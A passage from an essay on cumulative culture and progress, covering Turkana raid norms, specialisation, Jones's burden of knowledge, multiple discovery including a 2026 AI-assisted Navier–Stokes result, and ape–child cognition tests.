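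This is the best evidence that contact between groups helps even a non-human species to build on its existing tools. But nobody saw the tool sets develop. A simple tool set might be what remains after a community forgot part of a complex one, and neighbouring sites may have similar tools partly because they have similar food. The study found only a few cases of cumulative culture, and the researchers attribute this scarcity to limited contact between chimpanzee groups. They suggest that our ancestors began to move between groups more often and came to depend on exchanging knowledge.

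Lind and Lindenfors doubt that population can explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Early human relatives lived at low densities more than two million years ago, yet judging by their stone tools, they already had a richer culture than any chimpanzee community has today. Henrich's equation shows how more accurate copying could explain this. If chimpanzees lost 20 units of skill when copying a technique and humans lost 9, with the same spread of results, chimpanzees would need an effective population of about 270 million to maintain the technique.

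## What do institutions and division of labour add to shared knowledge?

People may know how to do something together and still fail to do it. Every farmer in a valley may know how to dig an irrigation canal but prefer that the others dig it. Those who use the canal without digging are free riders, like the imitators in Rogers' model. A similar problem arises when people trade, lend or divide up work, because each depends on others, often strangers, to keep an agreement.

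Groups handle these problems with norms, which are shared rules of behaviour, and with institutions, which are lasting systems of norms and ways to enforce them. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* counts a commitment as institutionalised if third parties punish whoever breaks it. Such enforcement ranges from the simplest case, in which a single bystander takes the victim's side, to that of a modern tenancy agreement, which the state enforces at public expense.

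### Cattle raids among the Turkana

The Turkana are a herding people of about a million in northern Kenya. They have no central authority that could raise an army, yet they gather several hundred warriors at a time to steal cattle from neighbouring peoples. The men in a raiding party are mostly not relatives or everyday companions. Each man has about a 1% chance of dying on a raid and makes little difference to its outcome, so he has a good reason to hang back.

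In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) examined 88 recent raids to find out why men fight. Some warriors deserted or acted like cowards, and their communities beat and fined them for it. During nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010, Mathew recruited nomadic herders while they were visiting a town, because the settlements outside it were at high risk of raids (*Supporting Information*).

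Punishing people takes effort and may provoke revenge, so everyone has a reason to leave it to somebody else. Researchers call this the second-order free-rider problem. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, told Turkana adults about an imaginary warrior who sees another man act like a coward on a raid. They disapproved of the warrior more if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately, and disapproved most if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also objected if he acted without consulting others. In their view, the group should agree on a punishment and the coward's age mates, men born within a few years of him, should carry it out.

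The Turkana therefore have norms about punishing as well as about fighting. The evidence for the punishment norms is weaker, because it comes from opinions about imaginary people, and Mathew heard of no real case of anyone directly sanctioning a man for failing to punish. Not all small societies rely on beatings and fines. The Tsimane, who farm in lowland Bolivia, more often withdraw from someone who lets them down.

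### How competition between groups could spread norms

The raids show that strangers can cooperate at great risk without a state, but they do not explain how the Turkana came to have these norms. Richerson, Henrich and colleagues credit cultural group selection. Groups start with different norms, and those whose norms help members work together grow, take territory or attract newcomers, which spreads their norms. Genes are less likely to spread this way because migrants bring their genes with them, making groups genetically more alike, but they can adopt local customs, which keeps groups culturally different.

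Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, give the example of two norms about livestock. One forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same norm, and the other forbids only stealing from relatives. The first norm is better for a group, but someone who adopts it alone in a group that follows the second loses out. The first norm can still spread if a group that follows it grows at the expense of a group that follows the second.

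If this process shaped cooperation, people should be more willing to help outsiders whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction with 759 people from the Turkana and three other Kenyan herding groups. They compared the groups on 49 norms and measured cultural difference by *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all variation in norms that lies between two groups rather than within them. *F*<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but was at most 0.058 between subgroups of the same ethnic group. They also asked participants how a character should treat someone from another group in 16 imagined situations. When *F*<sub>ST</sub> rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would favour cooperating fell by nearly half.

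This result fits the theory but does not prove it. Groups that lived further apart also differed more in culture, with a correlation of 0.93, so the effects of distance and culture are hard to separate, even though distance had no significant effect of its own in the analysis. The study also compared groups at a single point in time and did not follow any group as it grew or shrank because of its norms.

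The Rendille and the Samburu did not fit the pattern. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although the clan was culturally closer. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they need the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation, in which case it came more from bargaining than from selection between groups.

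### Did people design their institutions?

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that group selection adds nothing to ordinary historical explanation. Natural selection explains how things that copy themselves many times with random errors can come to look designed. Successful societies seldom work like this. The Roman Empire grew by conquering its neighbours, not by producing many small empires that slowly outnumbered the others. Leaders and reformers also invent institutions on purpose, so the changes are far from random.

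Pinker explains cooperation by kinship, the exchange of favours, concern for reputation, and coercion. He cites as support the Turkana study, which found that men avoid deadly risks unless others shame or beat them. In much of his essay, however, he attacks the idea that humans evolved an instinct to sacrifice themselves for their group, and the cultural theory does not need that instinct. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that people who face punishment for breaking a norm can follow it out of self-interest. The Turkana findings fit both Pinker's and the cultural theory's accounts of why warriors fight. The remaining dispute is whether people chose such norms because they foresaw the benefits, or whether groups that happened to have them did better.

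Experiments support part of each view. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that even modest punishment can produce a lot of cooperation without selection between groups. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which players could transfer their power to punish to one another. Free riding persisted when everyone kept that power, but groups went on cooperating when cooperative players who did not want to punish gave their power to others who did. People can therefore set up a simple institution by consent, without badly run groups having to die out first.

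People can misjudge how an institution will work. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which people cooperated less when punishers made money from punishing. Yet the players who stood to gain most from cooperation tended to choose games with paid punishers, which reduced their own expected earnings by nearly 20%. Most assumed that payment would lead to more punishment, and that more punishment would lead to more cooperation. If people can be wrong about such a simple arrangement, foresight alone is unlikely to have produced the complicated institutions that work. Trial and error and competition between groups probably helped select them.

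### How specialists hold more knowledge than one person can

People who can rely on strangers don't all have to learn the same things. Suppose each of 1,000 townspeople can learn ten crafts. If they all learn the same ten, the town has ten crafts. If nobody's crafts overlap, the town has 10,000, but each craft disappears when the one person who knows it dies.

In the earlier example of Henrich's equation, a hard skill declined unless about 4,550 people shared it. If each person can master only one such skill, a population of 10,000 can maintain two, and eight billion people could maintain about 1.8 million. The number of specialised skills can therefore grow in proportion to the population. This is a stronger reason to expect large societies to be powerful than the logarithmic effect of population in Henrich's equation.

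Specialists also depend on work they don't understand. The economist Leonard Read argued in 1958 that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because the people who supply its cedar, graphite, lacquer and glue never meet. Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025) recounts how Thomas Thwaites, a London design student, set out in 2009 to build a toaster from scratch. He first took apart one that cost £3.94 and found about 400 parts made of perhaps 100 materials.

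Thwaites decided he could manage with five materials, which he listed for The World (2013): copper for the wires and plug pins, iron to make steel for the grill and spring, nickel for the heating element, mica to wind the element around, and plastic for the case and insulation.

Thwaites described the results in Science Friday's *Searching For Meaning In A Cheap Toaster* (2011). He took a train to an iron mine and brought back a suitcase of ore. A professor of mineral extraction tried to help, but modern textbooks did not explain how one person could smelt iron, so Thwaites followed the woodcuts in a very early book on metallurgy. He used a dustbin as the furnace and a leaf blower as the bellows. After a day and a night, the iron he took out shattered when he hit it with a hammer. He never managed to make steel for the spring. An oil company would not give him crude oil, and the plastic he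 made from potato starch cracked. The finished toaster had bare copper wires, and it warmed some bread for about five seconds before its element melted. It took nine months and cost £1,187.54, according to OSU Institute for Materials Research's *The Toaster Project* (2012), or about 300 times the price of the original.

Thwaites was one amateur working on an art project, and a metallurgist would have done better with the iron. He could also have made toast more easily on a rack over a fire. But he had resources that an isolated person would lack, including Wikipedia, libraries, expert advice, trains and a machine for drawing wire. He lacked equipment, time and practised skill more than he lacked written information. Large projects such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, require far more specialists than a toaster does.

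### The burden of knowledge

Specialists still have to learn what others in their field know before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that this gets harder as knowledge grows, a problem he calls the burden of knowledge. Inventors can respond by studying longer, or by learning a narrower subject and working in teams. The first microprocessor, for example, began as Ted Hoff's idea, but he and his colleague Stan Mazor needed Federico Faggin to turn their design into a working chip because they did not know how.

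Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, and the average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Solo inventors also became more specialised, as their chance of switching fields between one patent and the next fell by about 6% per decade.

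Jones then compared fields by counting the patents each invention cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventions with more patents behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet the average age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field. Jones's explanation is that people avoid fields that require longer training than others for the same income. Inventors in fields with more to learn therefore divide the knowledge among more people.

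These trends could have other causes. Cheaper communication makes teamwork easier, and drug research may need large teams because it involves many kinds of laboratory work. *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that ideas inherently get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and raises the possibility that badly designed scientific institutions waste the extra research funding. Jones's comparison between fields is harder to explain by waste, because waste alone would not make teams larger in fields where inventions build on more earlier knowledge.

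### When learning leaves no time for discovery

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asks what happens if this burden keeps growing. In his main model, knowledge is a sequence of steps that people must learn in order, as students learn arithmetic before algebra. Everyone has a fixed amount of effort over a lifetime. They first copy what the previous generation knew, then use any remaining effort to discover new steps.

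In one version, each person has 1,000 units of effort. Copying a step takes 5 units and attempting a discovery takes 10. About half of the attempts fail. A typical person in the first generation can make 100 attempts and discover about 50 steps. In the second generation, copying those steps takes 250 units, leaving enough for 75 attempts and about 38 new steps. The third generation adds about 28. Progress slows as the total approaches 200 steps, because copying 200 steps takes all 1,000 units.

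Adding people doesn't raise this limit, because each person has the same limited time and effort to put into learning. A larger population can only find better versions of each step, and in Mesoudi's simulations this benefit levelled off at about 100 or 1,000 people, depending on how they chose what to copy. Inventions such as printing and new scientific instruments might make copying and discovery easier. Mesoudi found that if learning gets easier as knowledge grows, progress speeds up at first but still stops eventually, because learning always takes some effort.

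Mathematics seems to fit the model. British children learn arithmetic at about 5 to 7 and calculus at 16 to 18, and even master's students learn no mathematics discovered after about 1900. Mesoudi also cites later work by Jones showing that scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance at about 32 in 1900 and 38 in 2000.

But everyone in the model has to learn the same sequence, so there is no division of labour. In a real society, specialists can each learn a different sequence, and people can use a result without learning everything behind it, as a biologist uses a microscope without knowing how to grind a lens. The model is therefore better evidence of a limit on what one person can learn than of a limit on what a civilisation can know. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* points out that many other models avoid the limit by assuming that people learn faster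 when there is more left to learn, which need not be true.

### Which limits would bind any mind?

Several of these limits come from human biology. People are born knowing almost nothing, learn slowly and die, so every generation has to relearn what earlier ones knew. In Mesoudi's model, a mind that lived ten times as long, or needed a tenth of the effort to learn and discover, could reach about 2,000 steps instead of 200. A mind that could copy its knowledge directly into its successors would avoid most of the work of teaching them. It would also have less reason to specialise, because Jones's inventors do so mainly to save learning time.

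Other limits would apply to any mind. Its memory and speed would be finite, even if far greater than a person's. It could not make steel without ore and a furnace, and thinking faster would not make the ore smelt faster. If theory could not predict the result of an experiment, the mind would have to run it and wait. It would also need many hands or machines to do many jobs at once, and some way to coordinate them.

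Free riding comes from conflicting interests rather than slow learning. A Turkana warrior who hangs back during a raid understands the raid, but his interests differ from the group's. A more intelligent mind might design better agreements and notice sooner when others broke them, but as long as it depended on others with their own aims, it would still have to give them a reason to cooperate.

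## How much does progress depend on exceptional individuals?

A society of specialists could still owe most of its progress to a few exceptional people. If no number of ordinary physicists could replace one Newton, individual intelligence would matter more than population size or how well people copy each other.

The usual evidence against the view that progress depends on exceptional individuals is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. If several people reach an idea within a few years of each other, losing any one of them would not have delayed it for long. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They argued that any large population contains enough able people, so existing knowledge largely determines what somebody will invent next.

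The sociologist Robert Merton did the most to develop this idea. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn their attention to the problem. He noted that people had repeatedly reached this idea independently, and listed Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among them.

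Merton also made the bolder claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". When one scientist publishes, rivals usually stop working on the problem, so many discoveries that look unique might soon have been made by somebody else. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments, since they would have little reason to hurry into print if they thought nobody else could make the same discovery.

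Discoveries that stayed secret offer a better test, because they could not discourage or help anyone else. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left much of his electrical work unpublished. In the early 1770s he found that electric force weakens with the square of distance, a law Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. Others made both discoveries without his help, but the second took them another 46 years.

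### Natural selection and the telephone

Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in 1838, soon after reading Thomas Malthus's argument that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. He wrote a long essay on it in 1844 but did not publish it. Alfred Russel Wallace had the same idea in early 1858, while ill with fever in what is now Indonesia, and he too was thinking of Malthus. Both men reasoned that far more animals are born than can survive, and that helpful variations build up because the animals that have them survive more often. Wallace sent his essay to Darwin, whose friends presented both men's work at a meeting in London that July.

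Darwin's and Wallace's versions of natural selection differed. Darwin compared nature with animal breeding, in which people choose which variants reproduce. Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to nature, because in the wild they would die out or return to the ancestral form. He later decided that natural selection could not explain the human mind. Darwin also had 20 years of evidence, which he used in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

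Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at the theory of natural selection independently, but they had much the same preparation. Both had collected specimens in the tropics and read Charles Lyell's geology, and Wallace had read Darwin's account of his voyage on the *Beagle*. Without Darwin, biologists would probably still have had the theory in 1858, but they might have taken longer to accept it. The Scottish landowner Patrick Matthew had published a similar idea in 1831, in the appendix to a book on timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed.

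The telephone was a closer race. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application at the US Patent Office, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that Gray intended to apply for a patent. Both inventors had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire by giving each a different pitch, and both realised that a wire could also carry speech.

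In Gray's transmitter, the speaker's voice moved a rod in a liquid, which changed the electrical resistance. Bell's application focused on a magnetic transmitter and mentioned variable resistance only briefly, but he used a liquid transmitter to send his first clear sentence on 10 March. A patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, but this contradicted his earlier statement, and Bell denied it. Even if Bell took the liquid transmitter from Gray, both men had already filed plans for sending speech by wire, so the telephone did not depend on either of them alone.

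### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that multiple discoveries would be common even if discovery were a matter of luck. In his analogy, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for a random apple on a tree that has 1,000. About 368 apples are chosen by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two people and 80 by three or more.

Suppose the apples are possible discoveries. People grab 632 of them, and 264 of those, or about 42%, have more than one hand on them. Although 37% of all the apples are still on the tree, a historian who saw only the discoveries people had made might think that each was bound to be found.

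The numbers follow from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide. If people hit on each possible discovery μ times on average, the share that they hit on exactly *k* times is

*P*(*k*) = μ<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>−μ</sup> / *k*!

The share they miss is therefore e<sup>−μ</sup>. Different values of μ give the following results:

| Average hits per possible discovery (μ) | Missed | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
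|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

More than 95% of the discoveries people make would have to be multiples, made independently by more than one person, for fewer than 1% of possible discoveries to be missed. A 42% share of multiples is compatible with people missing more than a third of what they could have found. Some of those missed discoveries may only be delayed. If people keep searching at the same rate for as long again, the average number of times each possible discovery is made (μ) rises from 1 to 2, and the missed share falls to 14%.

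The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the chance model into a theory of scientific creativity. In his theory, discoveries come mainly from chance combinations of ideas, and logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter mostly because they help or restrict the combining.

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, by coincidence the same number as in Price's example. Of these, 179 were made independently by two people or teams, 51 by three, 17 by four, and 17 by five or more. If chance alone determined how many times each discovery was made, with an average of one, the counts would be about 184, 61, 15 and 4. The actual counts are close to these except for discoveries made five or more times, which were more common than predicted. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same kind of excess in more than 40 million journal articles. They conclude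 that it contradicts the simple chance model but supports Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical context.

We would expect an excess of this kind if some discoveries are easier than others or attract more attention. But this unevenness also means that people miss more discoveries, so the share of multiples can rise while discovery as a whole becomes less certain. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries are made 1.8 times on average and the other half 0.2 times, so the overall average is still one. Multiples then make up 55% of the discoveries people make, compared with 42% if every discovery has the same average, but people miss 49% of possible discoveries, compared with 37%.

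A list of discoveries also doesn't show how many others nobody could reach. If Price's tree had another 1,000 apples too high for anyone to touch, people would still grab the same apples and 42% of these would still be multiples, but 68% of all the apples would be left on the tree.

### When are two discoveries the same?

Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The more loosely a historian describes a discovery, the more people will seem to have made it. The list includes the steamboat, for example, but its inventors built quite different boats, and James Rumsey's moved by pumping out a jet of water. Similarly, historians often credit the conservation of energy to a dozen people in the 1830s and 1840s, but the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that they had discovered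 different parts of what later became one theory.

We also can't use the list's 148 cases to estimate how common multiples are, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), an overview of the debate, includes the objection that the theory does not account for these single discoveries. Merton answers that others would have made them later, but we can't check this once everyone knows about a discovery.

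Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, thinks criticism of the 1922 list may have held back research on simultaneous discovery. He wrote an algorithm to find "idea twins", pairs of papers that report the same discovery at about the same time. It looks for papers that later researchers habitually cite side by side for the same finding. The matching therefore relies on specialists in the field, who can judge better than a sociologist whether two results are equivalent. According to Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, the data set has 10,927 pairs. This shows that simultaneous discovery still happens regularly in science, but the algorithm was not designed to measure what share of all discoveries are multiples.

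Li and colleagues used a looser test. They counted papers as multiples if each independently displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the newer work instead of the older. Two papers can do this without making the same discovery, for example by improving an old method in different ways.

Protein structures allow a much stricter standard for simultaneous discovery, because two laboratories that map the same protein have found the same thing. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied a public database of these structures, and Clancy reports that they found simultaneous work on about 2.9% of the proteins. In the chance model, such a low share would mean that researchers had missed about 94% of the structures within their reach. But laboratories try to avoid projects that a rival has started, and they have little reason to map a protein again once its structure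 is public. A skilled team could often have replaced the one that succeeded, even though no second team tried. A low share of simultaneous discoveries is therefore weak evidence that individuals are irreplaceable, just as a high share is weak evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Researchers can study replaceability more directly by following what happens after a scientist dies. In 2010 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues published a study of 112 leading life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether co-authors had worked on similar ideas to the scientists who died than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that those scientists had supplied ideas as well as laboratories and contacts.

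A later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined how 452 such deaths affected the scientists' fields. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive.

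These studies indicate that one person can have a lasting effect on colleagues and on the direction of a field, but that a field does not stall after losing a star scientist and may even benefit from new people. Neither study can show what the dead scientists would have discovered. A field can publish as many papers as before without anyone knowing that it lacks an important idea.

Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule asked whether exceptional ability in youth predicts later achievement. They followed several thousand people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. If these percentages compound, a ten-point lead would correspond to about 29% more papers and 55% more citations. All these students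 were among the best in their countries, so differences in ability seem to matter even at the top.

Opportunity also mattered, because talent alone did not make people productive mathematicians if they lacked the universities, teachers or income to use it. Competitors from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries. The gap in papers was as large as the gap associated with a difference of about 16 points in the contest.

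The Olympiad study does not contradict Merton, because it measures how much a person produces, not how much would be missing without them. A high scorer may prove twice as many theorems as a classmate, but other people might have proved all of them within a few years. Merton did not think scientists were equally able. In a 1961 essay he described a genius as someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise take a large number of other scientists. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had found that others had independently made at least 32 of his discoveries. It took 30 scientists, several of them eminent, to duplicate those discoveries.

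### Who solved the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to "blow up", or reach infinite speed. In September 2026 two teams announced closely related answers about 12 hours apart.

The first team was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working privately. With a lot of help from AI, they proved that the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Then the AI company OpenAI announced that a system of about 10,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) had proved the same for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Both teams had their proofs checked by computer.

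Both also relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two built a blowup by adding together an infinite series of flows. By 2023 the method had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular outside force. The remaining problem was to make the force smooth.

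Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's result was not independent. He told the company that he had been putting all his drafts into Codex, its coding tool, and asked whether it had trained its model on them. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he says he got no answer about the training. He also says that almost nobody else he knew was using a smooth force, so he was alarmed to learn that OpenAI's proof used one. But he stresses that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data, and that he is not accusing anyone.

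OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the company began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two famous problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it. It says it gave separate groups of agents different official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including those that allow an outside force. If so, the agents did not need a tip to try adding a force. OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force.

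OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have had any influence, Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. That period includes August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but Buckmaster says they had used Codex throughout the project.

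The methods do not show whether OpenAI's system drew on the pair's drafts. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, said that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But he also said that the system had solved the Euler problem, the version with no outside force, by completely different means. The pair had not yet solved that version. The similarity in the Navier–Stokes proof could come from the pair's drafts or from publicly available papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

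Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, this is not a clean case of independent discovery, because both teams built on the same published method and a rumour about one team's success prompted the other to start. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that the problem can be solved and is worth the expense of an attempt. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set off a huge AI effort.

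The case fits Merton's conditions for when a discovery becomes likely. According to Córdoba, nobody believed ten years ago that the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. By September 2026, Tao described this kind of result as widely expected (*Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, 2026). The knowledge was in place, new AI tools had arrived, and several capable people had turned their attention to the problem.

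There was also more than one way to prove blowup. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which is a stronger result. They first found an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact one lies close to it, as Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had expected this approach to work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa probably made the first proof come sooner, but others might well have found a blowup without them.

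Alpöge's record could suggest that individuals still matter a great deal. In 2026 he also used AI models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, and to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But he works at a leading AI company and used an internal model for the last of these proofs, so it is hard to tell how much of this record reflects his ability and how much his access to better tools.

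### A mind outside the human range

This evidence suggests that scientists with similar training are fairly good substitutes for one another, although the wait for a substitute can range from a few weeks to several decades. Intelligence still matters. Darwin and Wallace could replace each other partly because both were very capable, whereas no number of chimpanzees would have replaced either of them.

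What a far more capable mind would add to progress depends on the kind of advantage it has. If it only makes more of the same sort of attempts that people make, the effect is like adding pickers at Price's tree. Raising the average number of hits per discovery from one to three would cut the share of missed discoveries from 37% to 5%, but a larger or better-organised population could do the same. Merton's account of Kelvin treats genius this way, as something that enough other scientists could match.

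A mind might instead make discoveries that no number of people would make. We can't estimate how many of these there are from the history of science, because single and multiple discoveries are both ones that people have made. The Olympiad results are weak evidence that greater ability still helps at the top of the human range. But they only compare gifted teenagers whose scores differ by a few points, so they don't show whether the trend continues far beyond that range.

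Such a mind would still need instruments and measurements, so its lead would be greatest where the necessary facts are already available but people haven't put them together, as in much of mathematics. To arrive at natural selection, Wallace needed years of collecting in the tropics as well as Malthus's work on population. A cleverer naturalist at home in 1858 would have had to rely on what other people had collected.

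## Why do only humans have a culture that keeps accumulating?

No number of chimpanzees could have done the work of Darwin or Wallace, and neither could anyone who lived 100,000 years ago. People then had brains about as large as ours, but no writing, metal or farms. Human power over the rest of nature has grown enormously since, and better brains can't explain it, because much of that growth came in the last few centuries, too quickly for much genetic change. People became more powerful because they accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, and because there were more of them to do so.

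In the nineteenth century, Wallace argued, in a passage Pinker quotes, that foraging peoples had brains very little inferior to a philosopher's and far better than their way of life required. Wallace underestimated how much intelligence foraging requires, as the Netsilik's techniques show, but he was right that people had the ability to do science long before they began doing it.

Chimpanzees live in groups, use tools and copy one another, but they have never built a city or planted a field. Group life and copying are therefore not enough to produce a culture like ours, and individuals of the two species must also differ in some way. The difference could be better reasoning, more accurate learning from others, language or a more tolerant temperament. Even if individual ability explains how humans differ from chimpanzees, culture can explain how humans changed over time.

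### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) proposed in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* that humans are born with special skills for learning from other people, and that most of their other mental advantages come from using those skills. If so, young children should be no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with people. If the difference were only greater general intelligence, humans should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

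The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Each completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in all. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards and comparing quantities. The social ones included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching a person do it. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on a few of the tasks:

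| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution to a puzzle | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The overall scores fit the prediction well, but although children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, each did better on some of them. Chimpanzees were better at using a stick, adding quantities and following rewards that changed places. Children were better at all three tasks that required working out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to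 the ability Tooby and DeVore proposed than to a special talent for social learning.

The tie is also weak evidence that children and chimpanzees reason equally well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did largely as well as apes. If the tests barely separate chimpanzees from monkeys, they may also miss differences between chimpanzees and children. Children also overtake chimpanzees on physical tasks when they are slightly older. Herrmann's team attributes this progress to learning from others, but a supporter of the cognitive niche could say that reasoning takes longer to mature.

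### Was the comparison fair?

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) criticise this experiment and eight others that compared apes with humans. They argue that the groups differed in test setting, earlier experience, recruitment, procedure and usually age, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from evolution. Herrmann's children, for example, were 2 years old, while the apes were 3 to 21. The children had also grown up with adults who pointed at things and handed them objects, whereas most captive apes have had much less of this experience.

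Such details can change a result. In one experiment that Leavens and colleagues criticise, researchers placed toys less than 2 m from one-year-olds and food 6 m from apes. About half the children pointed from where they were, but every ape moved closer first. When Leavens's team tested 166 chimpanzees with food roughly as close as the children's toys had been, about half of them signalled without moving closer.

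According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, the late primatologist Christophe Boesch complained that researchers demand proof that apes learn their customs by imitation or teaching, but take this for granted in humans.

Leavens's team points out that researchers test apes through bars or mesh, and *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites evidence that dogs do worse behind a barrier. This objection is weaker against Herrmann's experiment, because the children also sat behind a clear panel, as some of the apes did. The apes were bolder than the children with new objects and people, so shyness doesn't explain their low social scores. The difference in upbringing is harder to dismiss, and studies of apes that grew up with people are the best way to assess it.

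### Apes raised by humans

Franklin's men had human minds but lacked the local culture, while an ape living in a human home has an ape's mind but years of access to human culture.

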